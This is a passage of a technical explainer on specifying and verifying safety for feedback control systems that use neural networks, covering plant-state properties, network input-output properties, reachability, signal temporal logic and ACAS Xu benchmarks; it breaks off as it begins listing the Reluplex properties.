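# Safety specifications for control systems with neural networks: conditions on the plant's state and input-output properties of the network

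## A neural network inside a control loop, and the two places where safety can be specified

A neural network control system is a feedback control system in which a trained neural network chooses the control action, such as a car's steering angle or an aircraft's turn. An engineer can define safety requirements for such a system by describing physical situations it must never enter, such as an aircraft coming within 500 feet of another, or by specifying what the network must output for certain inputs. Both are mathematical statements that software can try to prove or refute. A proof of one does not by itself establish the other, because only the first describes the behavior of the physical system.

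### The control loop

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state, the control action and any outside disturbance, such as wind or a bump in the road, together determine what the plant does next. The state, written x, is a list of physical quantities such as positions, speeds and headings. A sensor measures some of these quantities, and preprocessing software turns the measurements into the network's input. The network computes a control action, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again. The closed loop is this whole system running over time. "Open loop" refers to analysis of the network alone, without the plant's motion.

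Digital controllers act at regular intervals, and the length of the interval is the sampling period. With time counted in sampling periods, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, two equations describe the loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

u(t) = N(h(x(t)))

The function f is the plant's equations of motion over one period, u is the control action, d is the disturbance and N is the network. The function h covers everything between the plant and the network's input layer: the sensor, any change of coordinates, and the embedding, which converts physical quantities into the scaled numbers that the network receives. A trajectory is a sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), ... that satisfies both equations. Substituting the second equation into the first eliminates u and leaves a single rule that takes one state to the next. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*,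 write this rule for the simplest case, with no disturbance and a controller that takes the state itself as input, and note that verification in control rarely concerns a network alone.

To pose a safety question one needs a few more ingredients. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, collect them in their definition of a neural feedback system: a set I of starting states, a set E of admissible disturbances, a time step δ, a horizon of T steps, a set G of goal states and a set A(t) of unsafe states for each step t. Their next state is

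x + (F(x) + B·N(x) + ε)·δ, for any ε in E,

where F(x) is the rate at which the state would change with no control and no disturbance, and the matrix B determines how the control action enters. In the notation above, f is this whole expression and h does nothing. They call the system safe if every trajectory from I reaches G within the horizon and no trajectory is in A(t) at step t. Because A may change from step to step, a moving obstacle fits the definition. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) has a nearly identical definition with one fixed set of unsafe states, plus a domain that contains every state its authors expect in operation. That addition is sensible, since a trained network will produce some output for any input at all, including inputs far from anything in its training data.

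### Conditions on trajectories and conditions on the network

A plant predicate is a true-or-false condition on the state, such as "the distance to the car ahead exceeds 10 m". A plant property requires that such predicates hold, or never hold, along every trajectory of the closed loop. The usual safety requirement has this shape:

for every x(0) in I, every sequence of disturbances in E and every t up to T: x(t) is not in A(t).

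An input-output property concerns a single evaluation of the network. If z is an input, P a precondition and Q a postcondition, the requirement reads:

for every z: if P(z) holds, then Q(z, N(z)) holds.

The second formula contains neither t nor f, so anyone who has the network file and the conditions P and Q can start checking it. Checking the plant property also requires the equations of motion f, the sensor and preprocessing h, the starting states, the range of disturbances and the time horizon.

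If a car carries four passengers instead of one, it brakes more slowly. This changes f, so a plant property that was true may become false even though the network is the same. The network's input-output properties are unaffected. Retraining the network can change whether either kind of property holds, so both need to be checked again. A proof of a plant property applies to the model, and it no longer covers the real car if the car's behaviour leaves the range that f and E allow. A proof of an input-output property avoids this modelling error because it is about the actual network file, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. But the file contains no information about whether a given input z ever arises on the road, or what happens to the car after the network responds.

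Research is divided in the same way. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, observe that researchers who verify networks usually write specifications as predicates over the network's outputs, while those who verify control systems containing networks write them over the plant's states. Each group has its own annual competition for software tools. The Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020, covers the open-loop problem, and ARCH-COMP, a competition on continuous and hybrid systems, has had a category for the closed-loop problem since 2019. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the plant model in a closed-loop problem as typically a set of ordinary differential equations or a hybrid automaton, which combines differential equations with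 discrete switches between modes. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still describe the two problems and their competitions in separate paragraphs of their survey of techniques.

### System, environment, specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a system. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical procedure that takes three inputs: a system S, a model E of its environment, and a specification Φ that S must satisfy when composed with E. The procedure ends with a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete input or trajectory that violates Φ. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) expresses the verification problem as whether S ∥ E satisfies φ, where S ∥ E means the system and its environment running together. Verification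 is also often inconclusive in practice. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues document, reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

Both kinds of requirement fit this scheme. For a plant property, S is the network together with its sensor and the vehicle, E holds the disturbances and the surrounding traffic, and Φ is a condition on trajectories. The modeller decides where the vehicle ends and the environment begins, and in collision avoidance it is convenient to count the other aircraft as part of the plant. For an input-output property, S is only N, the precondition P plays the part of E, and the postcondition Q is Φ. The claim that a network has been "verified" therefore has no definite meaning unless E and Φ are known.

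Seshia and colleagues went on to sort the specifications that they found in the literature by meaning. They add that the categories overlap.

- A system-level specification is a property of the entire system that contains the network, such as a minimum distance between a car and every obstacle.
- Input-output robustness requires that small changes to an input never push the output into a set of wrong answers.
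- Input-output relations are the pairs of precondition and postcondition above.
- Semantic invariance requires the same output for all inputs in an equivalence class, for instance for images that differ only in where in the frame the car appears.
- Monotonicity requires that an increase in the input, in some stated ordering, never lowers the output. If two loan applicants differ only in income, the richer one should not fare worse.
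- Fairness limits the influence of sensitive attributes on a decision, often in terms of probabilities.
- Distributional assumptions concern where inputs come from, typically that they follow the same distribution as the training data.
- Coverage criteria specify what a set of tests must exercise.
- Temporal specifications apply to networks with internal memory, such as recurrent networks, and to reinforcement learning.
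- Specifications on the learning algorithm concern the training procedure and its code, whatever network comes out.

Of these, the system-level specification is the natural place to state properties of the plant. Robustness, input-output relations, semantic invariance and monotonicity all concern the function that the network computes and don't involve equations of motion. Seshia and colleagues also classify properties by how many runs of a system are needed to show a violation. One run is enough for a trace property, such as an input-output relation or robustness around one fixed input. A hyperproperty may require comparing two or more runs. Monotonicity and robustness over all inputs are hyperproperties because a violation consists of a pair of inputs, neither of which is a violation on its own.

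Which of these specifications makes sense depends on the network's job. Seshia and colleagues distinguish networks that only do perception inside a larger loop, networks that turn sensor data directly into control, networks that make decisions outside any loop (approving loans, say), and networks that perform ordinary programming tasks such as sorting. The distinction between system and component disappears for the loan network, because the network is the whole system, but it matters a great deal for perception. Seshia and colleagues argue that when a network's task is to imitate human perception, a formal specification of that task is very hard and perhaps impossible to write. In the 2021 talk, Seshia illustrates the problem by asking, "How do you specify 'a car'?" An input-output property for a car detector would need a precondition over pixel values that is true of exactly those images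 that contain a car. Nobody has such a formula, which is a large part of the reason for training a network.

The task of the whole system is much easier to write down. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system, in which a camera feeds a network that detects obstacles and a controller then applies the brakes:

G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ]

G means "at every moment", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula is about positions and motion. As Seshia points out, it doesn't include the network's inputs or outputs.

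This argument seems right, but it applies only to networks that do perception. Many networks in control loops receive a handful of physical measurements in known units, for which preconditions are easy to write. Not every system-level requirement is easy to write, either. Seshia and colleagues claim precision "at least for engineered systems", and Farrell and colleagues include "avoid collisions with pedestrians" among their examples of properties that are difficult even to define. Specifying perception remains an unsolved problem eight years on, and Farrell and colleagues still call for new specification languages for it. Meanwhile, Seshia and colleagues have proposed defining robustness in terms of the objects in a scene instead of pixels.

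### The recurring example: ACAS Xu

Much of the work on both kinds of specification uses ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X family of airborne collision avoidance systems for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for each situation offline and stored the results in a very large table. To save space, researchers proposed a set of neural networks that approximate the table and take up about a thousandth of the space. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, made these networks a test case for verification software, and Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later analysed them in closed loop. The networks belong to an early prototype, so these results are not about any system in service.

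The controlled aircraft is the ownship and the other one is the intruder. Once a second the system takes in seven quantities:

| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance between ownship and intruder | ft |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | ft/s |
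| v_int | speed of the intruder | ft/s |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | none |

The system outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak advisory is a turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong one is a turn at 3 degrees per second. The designers used a separate network for each combination of previous advisory (five choices) and τ (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), which makes 45 networks. The remaining five quantities are the inputs to each network. Each network has 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons. Katz and colleagues give 8 layers and 300 nodes for the same networks, and the layer counts agree if the input and output layers are included.

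Bak and Tran model the plant as two aircraft in a horizontal plane. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship keeps its speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the sensors make no errors. In the loop equations, d is zero and h is exact. The state x contains both aircraft's positions and velocities, and τ. The simplest approach is to include the previous advisory in x too, since the choice of network depends on it.

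In this example of one pass through the loop, the ownship starts at the origin and flies along the x-axis at 800 ft/s. The intruder starts at (30,000, 40,000) ft and flies the opposite way at 600 ft/s. The aircraft are at the same altitude, so τ is 0. Then h gives ρ = √(30,000² + 40,000²) = 50,000 ft, θ = arctan(4/3) ≈ 0.927 and ψ = π ≈ 3.142. Suppose the network's advisory is strong right. During the next second, the ownship turns 3 degrees (0.052 rad) clockwise while both aircraft keep moving. Now ρ is about 49,190 ft and θ is about 1.003. The relative heading ψ would be 3.194, but the angles run only from −π to π, so the next network receives −3.089. This input has changed by more than 6, although each aircraft has flown only a few hundred feet. The jump comes from h, so studying f or N separately would not reveal it.

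A near mid-air collision, as Bak and Tran define it, is a state in which the horizontal separation ρ is less than 500 ft and the time to loss of vertical separation τ is zero. This is a plant predicate. They let encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's operating range. The plant property is then:

The two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision from any starting state in which they are more than 60,760 ft apart, for any speeds in the operating range.

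Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second, when the system acts, so they can miss a collision that happens between checks. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at the top speed of 1,200 ft/s, approach each other at 2,400 ft/s and cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds. Bak and Tran note that known methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the set of starting states, but their definition of a path does not include that time.

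For an input-output property one can take the third in the list that Katz and colleagues checked, which Bak and Tran paraphrase roughly as follows:

If the intruder is directly ahead and is moving towards the ownship, the network advises a turn.

This property applies to a single evaluation of the network. The precondition is a set of ranges for ρ, θ, ψ and the speeds, and the postcondition excludes clear of conflict as the output. The specification is partial because it leaves open which way to turn and does not restrict the output for inputs outside those ranges. A complete input-output specification would have to define the acceptable advisories for every input, which is close to rewriting the original table. The collision requirement allows any choice of advisory as long as the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran found trajectories that violate this requirement even under their ideal assumptions.

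## Specifying safety as a condition on the plant's state

The choice of unsafe states, starting states, disturbance bounds and time horizon determines what a proof of a plant property is worth.

### The parts of the specification

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) gives every part of such a specification for the ACAS Xu networks. The unsafe set contains all states with the aircraft less than 500 ft apart. An encounter begins when the ownship's sensors first detect the intruder, so the starting positions form a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship, and the starting headings are those that take the intruder into the circle. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. There are no disturbances, since the intruder flies straight. The goal set contains all states with the intruder back outside the circle,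 where the encounter ends. Clavière and colleagues estimate that this happens within 20 seconds and use that as the horizon.

For most encounters the estimate is generous. Two aircraft flying head-on approach each other at 1,300 ft/s and cross the 16,000 ft circle in about 12 seconds. But an intruder that enters from directly to the right, on a heading 10 degrees to the left of the ownship's, moves at only about 150 ft/s relative to the ownship. If neither aircraft turned, it would stay inside the circle for more than a minute, and a proof for 20 seconds would cover only the first part of the encounter.

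Changing only the disturbance bounds can change whether a system meets its safety specification. One benchmark in ARCH-COMP, the competition for closed-loop verification tools, is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises climbs and descents. The pilot's response is treated as a disturbance. After most advisories, the pilot may choose among three accelerations, and the specification requires the aircraft to stay separated for every choice. Some tools cannot account for all the choices, so the competition lets them assume a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, or one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). For an ownship that starts out descending at 22.5 ft/s, two of the tools proved the system safe under the first assumption and found a violation under the second.

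Akinwande and colleagues put the parts together using sets. Let next(X) be the set of all states that can follow some state in X after one step, under any disturbance in E. Put X₀ = I and Xₜ₊₁ = next(Xₜ), so that Xₜ contains every state that the closed loop can be in after t steps. The avoid property is:

for every t from 0 to T: Xₜ ∩ A(t) = ∅

For the reach property, let Xₜ(x) be the set that results if the loop starts from the single state x:

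for every x in I there is a t from 0 to T such that Xₜ(x) ⊆ G

Without disturbances, Xₜ(x) contains a single state, and the formula means that every trajectory enters the goal set at some point. With disturbances, the formula is stricter because it requires all trajectories from x to be in the goal set at the same step. If a drone flies through a gate at step 7 in still air and at step 8 in a headwind, both trajectories reach the gate, but never at the same step, so the formula is false.

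A goal set is optional. The usual reason to add one is that a car can satisfy any sensible avoid property by staying parked.

### Time limits and the time between samples

The effect of the horizon is easy to see in a small example. A car follows another at a distance of d metres, and distances of 10 m or less are unsafe. Once a second the controller closes half of the gap in excess of 10 m, and wind and bumps change the result by up to half a metre:

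d(t+1) = d(t) − (d(t) − 10)/2 + e(t), with e(t) between −0.5 and 0.5

The starting distance is between 20 and 30 m. The shortest possible distance is 14.5 m after one second, 11.75 m after two, 10.38 m after three and 9.69 m after four. So the avoid property is true for T = 3 and false for T = 4.

If the controller aims for 12 m instead, then d(t+1) = d(t)/2 + 6 + e(t). The avoid property now holds for every T, but computing X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on can't prove this by itself, because the computation never ends. A proof for unlimited time can use an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting states and that the closed loop cannot leave in one step. The set of all distances above 10 m is an inductive invariant, since d(t) > 10 implies d(t+1) > 5 + 6 − 0.5 = 10.5. This set contains no unsafe state, so the car never gets too close.

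A time limit also determines whether a finite trajectory can disprove a goal property. No finite trajectory disproves "the car eventually reaches the goal", since the car might still arrive later. If the property sets a deadline, a trajectory that reaches the deadline without having reached the goal is a counterexample. For an avoid property, a finite trajectory that enters the unsafe set is a counterexample with or without a time limit.

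The formulas above, like Bak and Tran's once-a-second checks, do not cover the time between steps. Clavière and colleagues call an earlier closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu "not totally sound" for this reason. In their own version, t is a real number, and they use validated simulation to compute an enclosure of the solution of the differential equations over each entire control period. An avoid property has to be checked throughout each period, but for a goal it's enough to show that the plant is in the goal set at one instant.

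Discrete models add another error. The next-state rule that Akinwande and colleagues use is an Euler step, which treats the rate of change as constant during the step. For a car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², Euler steps of 0.1 s give a position of 24.5 m after 5 seconds, while the true position is 25 m. A proof about the discrete model applies to the continuous model only if the disturbance set is large enough to include such errors.

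### Signal temporal logic

Sets work well for "never enter A" and "reach G", but many requirements have conditions and deadlines inside them. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its formulas start from predicates of the form μ > 0, where μ is a quantity computed from the plant's signals. "The distance exceeds 10 m" becomes distance − 10 > 0. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, give the standard rules for combining predicates, along with a number for each formula, the satisfaction margin:

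| Formula | True at time t if | Satisfaction margin at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ > 0 | μ is positive at t | the value of μ at t |
| not φ | φ is false | minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true | the larger of the two margins |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at all times from t+a to t+b | the smallest margin of φ in that interval |
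| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some time from t+a to t+b | the largest margin of φ in that interval |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some time t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ is true up to t′ | the best value, over all t′, of the smaller of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's lowest margin up to t′ |

The implication φ ⇒ ψ is short for "(not φ) or ψ". In this language, a collision requirement for ACAS Xu could be written as "(distance at least 500 ft) until[0,20] (distance above 8,000 ft)". This formula combines an avoidance requirement with a reachability requirement and doesn't constrain the aircraft after the encounter ends.

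In this notation, the emergency braking requirement from Seshia and colleagues is "always (moving ⇒ distance exceeds Δ)", with no time bounds. The condition "moving" keeps the formula true when a pedestrian walks up to a stationary car. But a car parked closer than Δ to a wall can't drive away, even in reverse, without violating the formula, which probably wasn't intended. Problems like this are easy to miss in a requirement that looks obviously right, and no verification tool will detect them, because the tool takes the formula as given.

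Operators can be nested. Kötz and colleagues study a magnet that floats above a coil, with a neural network controlling the current. The magnet should follow a reference position set by an outside signal. One of their specifications requires that, at all times from 1 to 37 seconds, if the magnet is off its reference by more than a tolerance, then within 2 seconds it is back within the tolerance and stays there for 1 second. The formula needs an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always".

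### The satisfaction margin and the search for violations

Truth values are of little help to a search, since a near miss and a comfortable pass both count as "true". The satisfaction margin tells them apart. (Most of the literature calls it "robustness", which invites confusion with the robustness of networks.) Consider the formula "always distance exceeds 10 m" and two recordings of the distance, one value per second:

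- 30, 22, 16, 12.5, 11 m. Subtracting 10 gives 20, 12, 6, 2.5 and 1. The smallest value is the margin, +1.
- 30, 20, 13, 9, 8 m. Subtracting 10 gives 20, 10, 3, −1 and −2. The margin is −2.

The trajectory satisfies the formula if the margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. The size of the margin shows how much error the result can tolerate. In the first recording, every distance could be wrong by up to 0.9 m and the formula would still be true. But the margin depends only on the worst moment, so a car that gets 2 m too close has a margin of −2 whether it stays there for one second or a minute.

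The margin is harder to interpret when a formula mixes quantities such as speed and distance. If "moving" means speed > 0, the margin of the braking condition at one moment is the larger of −speed and distance − Δ. A car moving at 1 m/s that is 3 m too close has a margin of max(−1, −3) = −1, in metres per second. If the car is stationary and too close, the margin is 0, which doesn't settle whether the formula is true. Kötz and colleagues mention that falsification tools have trouble with signals of very different magnitudes, and that at least one tool manipulates the structure of the formula to get around this.

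Falsification is the search for a trajectory with a negative margin. In its simplest form, a tool picks a starting state and a disturbance, simulates the closed loop, and computes the margin. An optimisation algorithm then chooses the next starting state and disturbance to try to lower the margin. If the first recording above came from one attempt and the second from the next, the search would stop at the second recording, which is a counterexample. The tool needs no information about the network or the plant except how to run them.

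Kötz and colleagues try to use fewer runs. Their method learns a model of the closed loop from the runs so far and turns it into a short formula. An optimiser then uses this formula to search for the input signal with the lowest margin. The optimiser needs smooth functions, but the minimum of several numbers isn't smooth, so the method replaces min(a₁, ..., aₘ) with −(1/k)·log(e^(−k·a₁) + ... + e^(−k·aₘ)), where k = 2 in their experiments. For the two recordings above, this gives 0.98 and −2.06 instead of 1 and −2. The method then runs the real system with the signal it found. If the predicted violation doesn't occur, the counterexample was spurious, and the method adds the new run to the training data to improve the model.

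On the magnet, this method found violations of two specifications in every attempt, within at most four rounds. It found violations of a third, about how the magnet settles in the first three seconds, in 6 of 10 attempts. The counterexamples change the reference position rapidly. They may not reveal a fault in the network, since any magnet takes time to move and no controller could follow a reference that jumps often enough. The specification may allow reference signals that it should exclude.

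Clavière and colleagues point out that falsification can show that a system is unsafe, but a search that finds no violation does not show that the system is safe.

### Proof by reachability

A forward reachability tool computes the sets X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and checks whether any of them overlaps the unsafe set. For a network in a loop with a nonlinear plant, the exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the tool computes an over-approximation of each one, a simpler set (such as a box) that contains Xₜ. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, then neither does Xₜ, and the proof is valid. If it does contain unsafe states, the plant may never be able to reach any of them, so the tool has to return "unknown".

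This can happen quickly. The car that aims for 12 m is safe for unlimited time, but a tool that analyses the network and plant separately cannot verify this for even two seconds. For distances from 20 to 30 m, the network's output (d − 12)/2 ranges from 4 to 9, and the plant subtracts this output from the distance. Without a record of which output belongs to which distance, the tool has to allow for a car at 20 m whose network closes the gap by 9 m. After one step it computes a range of 10.5 to 26.5 m, although the true range is 15.5 to 21.5 m. After two steps it computes 2.75 to 27.75 m, which includes unsafe distances, although the true range is 13.25 to 17.25 m.

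Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) introduced an early set of benchmarks in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* and warned that simply joining a tool for differential equations to a tool for networks leads to "severe overestimation errors". Newer tools therefore track how the network's output depends on the state. Akinwande and colleagues go further and analyse all time steps in a single computational graph.

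Tools also split the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. In the example, pieces 1 m wide are enough for two steps, with the piece from 20 to 21 m giving ranges of 15 to 17.5 m and then 11.75 to 16.5 m. At the third step, the lower end falls to 9 m, and the tool has to split further. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables and depends heavily on the tool. For a pendulum benchmark in the 2025 competition, NNV used 1,400 pieces and JuliaReach used 12 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

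An "unknown" is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the system. In the 2026 results for a quadrotor with six uncertain starting quantities, each between −0.4 and 0.4, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the aircraft reaches its target altitude and stays there. JuliaReach could prove this only when each quantity was between −0.004 and 0.004, which reduces the volume of the set of starting states to a trillionth of the original.

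Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes the states from which the closed loop can enter it. For the car that aims for 10 m, the unsafe distances are those up to 10 m. The car can reach them in one step from distances up to 11 m, in two from up to 13 m, in three from up to 17 m and in four from up to 25 m. The starting distances run from 20 to 30 m, so they first overlap with these sets at four steps, which agrees with the forward calculation. The backward calculation also shows that the starting distances from 20 to 25 m are the ones that can lead to an unsafe distance in four steps. For the car that aims for 12 m, only distances up to 9 m can lead to an unsafe distance in one step, and these are already unsafe. The calculation therefore ends after one step and proves that the car stays safe for unlimited time from every safe starting distance.

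The drawback of backward analysis is that the tool has to find all network inputs that produce a given set of outputs. Many different inputs can produce the same output, and they may lie in separate regions. Over-approximation is sound in this direction too, but it marks some harmless states as dangerous. JuliaReach's library can propagate sets through a network forward and backward. A related kind of analysis derives a control envelope, which gives every safe action for each state, without assuming a particular controller. Researchers often do this in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations.

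### Dependence on the plant model

A proof applies only to the model, so even small modelling choices matter. In Bak and Tran's closed-loop model of ACAS Xu, the ownship follows each advisory immediately. In their closed-loop model of the same system, Clavière and colleagues allow the controller up to one second to compute, so each advisory takes effect one period after the measurement it is based on. During that second, two aircraft flying head-on at the speeds in their example come 1,300 ft closer, more than twice the radius of the unsafe zone. A proof for the model without the delay would not show that an aircraft with the delay is safe. Both models also let the ownship reach its new turn rate instantly, which Clavière and colleagues acknowledge is "not quite realistic".

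Changing only when the network updates its output can change whether the system meets a safety condition. In ARCH-COMP's pendulum benchmark, the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and keeps its output constant in between. The angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified this. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only networks that react continuously, and under that assumption it found a trajectory that is still outside the range at 0.5 seconds.

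Model errors are easier to catch in counterexamples than in proofs. Kötz and colleagues can test a suspected violation by running the real system once, but a proof can't be tested this way because it covers infinitely many trajectories. The usual protection is a disturbance set large enough to include the difference between model and plant. In the example with the 12 m target, the proof still holds if each step is off by up to 1 m. If each step can be off by 1.2 m, the distance can fall below 10 m after five steps. A larger disturbance set protects against more errors, but it also makes the reachable sets larger and the answer "unknown" more likely.

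### How ARCH-COMP writes its specifications

The category for neural network control systems at ARCH-COMP 2026 had four tools and 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of equations of motion, a trained network, a control period, a box of starting states and a requirement with a time limit. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons.

The adaptive cruise control benchmark dates back to the 2019 collection. The controlled car, or ego car, starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind a lead car that is travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The lead car then begins to brake at about 2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds, the distance D_rel between the cars must satisfy

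D_rel ≥ 10 + 1.4 · v_ego

where v_ego is the ego car's speed in m/s. This is a headway condition: at 30 m/s it requires 52 m. All four tools verified it, in times between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues needed about 305 seconds for the same condition on a different computer.

The verified claim is weaker than it sounds, because an ego car that ignored the lead car and held its speed at 30.2 m/s would also meet the condition for the full 5 seconds. By the benchmark's equations, the distance between the cars would then be at least about 67 m, and the condition requires 52.3 m. The ego car would break the condition only after about 6.6 seconds. The benchmark can therefore catch a network that speeds up dangerously, but not one that fails to brake. A horizon of 10 seconds would make it a better test.

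A system can also violate its safety condition without an accident. Sasaki and colleagues describe the question as whether there is a collision, but a car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m behind the car in front, violates the condition without colliding. The VerticalCAS benchmark requires a vertical separation of more than 100 ft during the first ten seconds, although the aircraft lose their horizontal separation only after 25 seconds. A "falsified" verdict therefore means that the aircraft came within 100 ft of each other's altitude while they were still far apart horizontally.

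The unicycle benchmark is a goal-reaching task. A simple model of a car starts near the position (9.5, −4.5) and has 10 seconds to reach a state in which its x coordinate is within 0.6 of zero, its y coordinate within 0.2, its heading within 0.06 rad and its speed within 0.3. A small disturbance acts on the acceleration. Three tools verified the task, but JuliaReach verified a version in which the disturbance is an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes during the run. JuliaReach's developers also found in simulations that the car reaches the goal only at the last moment, which left little room for over-approximation.

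| Benchmark | Requirement | Verdicts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | keep the headway for 5 s | verified by all four tools |
| Unicycle | reach the goal box within 10 s | verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Robot navigation, standard network | avoid an obstacle for 6 s and be in the goal region at 6 s | verified by CORA and CROWN-Reach; JuliaReach could not verify it |
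| Single pendulum | angle between 0 and 1 rad from 0.5 to 1 s | verified by three tools; falsified by immrax with continuous feedback |
| Spacecraft docking | speed at most 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance for 40 s | unknown for CORA and JuliaReach |

No tool has solved the docking benchmark. In CORA's analysis, the simulated trajectories look stable, but the computed reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of the requirement. The starting set probably also contributes. In its worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and moves at 0.396 m/s, and the limit at that distance is 0.403 m/s. The initial margin is therefore less than 0.01 m/s, so even a tiny over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach verified the requirement when its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

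The competition distributes these specifications as plain text, and each team translates them for its own tool. The translations can therefore differ, as with the constant disturbance, and it can be unclear what a verdict means. The specification for a benchmark on controlling a spacecraft's attitude gives a set of states to avoid, followed by a statement that the aim is to show that the specification does not hold. The published table lists immrax's result as falsified, while the accompanying text says that immrax verified the benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard file format that would state the starting set and the property explicitly, similar to the existing VNN-LIB format for properties of networks alone.

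## Specifying a network by preconditions and postconditions

An input-output property of a network N requires that P(z) implies Q(z, N(z)) for every input z. The precondition P usually gives a range for each component of z. The postcondition Q usually compares the outputs with constants or with each other, but it may also involve z, for example by requiring a steering command to stay within 0.1 of a linear function of z. Robustness is the special case in which P describes all inputs close to a given one and Q limits how much the output may change.

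### Searching for a violation

Running the network on many inputs can't establish such a property, because P nearly always allows far too many inputs to try. Verification tools instead negate the property and look for a solution:

there is a z such that P(z) holds and Q(z, N(z)) does not.

If a tool finds such a z, it reports "satisfiable", and z is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it reports "unsatisfiable", and the property holds. These words are easy to misread because they describe the search for a violation, not the requirement. Tools work this way because good algorithms already exist for deciding whether a set of constraints has a solution. A counterexample is also easy to check by running the network on it once.

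Consider a network with one input z and two neurons, where ReLU(a) = max(0, a):

y = ReLU(2z − 1) − ReLU(z − 0.8)

The property is that y ≤ 0.9 whenever z is between 0 and 1. A violation would be a z in that range with y > 0.9.

The fastest method is to compute a range for each part of the formula. For z between 0 and 1, 2z − 1 is between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU is between 0 and 1. Similarly, z − 0.8 is between −0.8 and 0.2, so the second ReLU is between 0 and 0.2. The output y is therefore between 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 and 1 − 0 = 1. This doesn't prove the postcondition, because the upper bound is above 0.9. It doesn't give a counterexample either, because no z gives y = 1. The first ReLU is 1 only if z = 1, and the second is 0 only if z ≤ 0.8.

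Splitting the range at z = 0.8 solves the problem:

- For z from 0 to 0.8, the second ReLU is 0. Then y = ReLU(2z − 1), which is at most 0.6.
- For z from 0.8 to 1, the inputs of both ReLUs are at least 0, so neither ReLU changes anything. Then y = (2z − 1) − (z − 0.8) = z − 0.2, which is at most 0.8.

The maximum of y is therefore 0.8, and the property holds. The proof needs both the split and the combined formula z − 0.2, because with the split alone, the simple range calculation still gives an upper bound of 1 on the second part. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.7, the formula would give a counterexample, such as z = 0.95 with y = 0.75.

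A ReLU neuron is active if it passes its input on unchanged and inactive if it outputs 0. Once a tool has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear function and the search is easy. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Their algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs, which often shows that a neuron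 can only be in one state. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons settled all the others. Reluplex took at most 93 seconds on each of eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, while the general-purpose solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them within four hours.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

An ACAS Xu network outputs five scores, one for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. "The network advises a turn" therefore means that the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of this kind in physical units. These are three of them:

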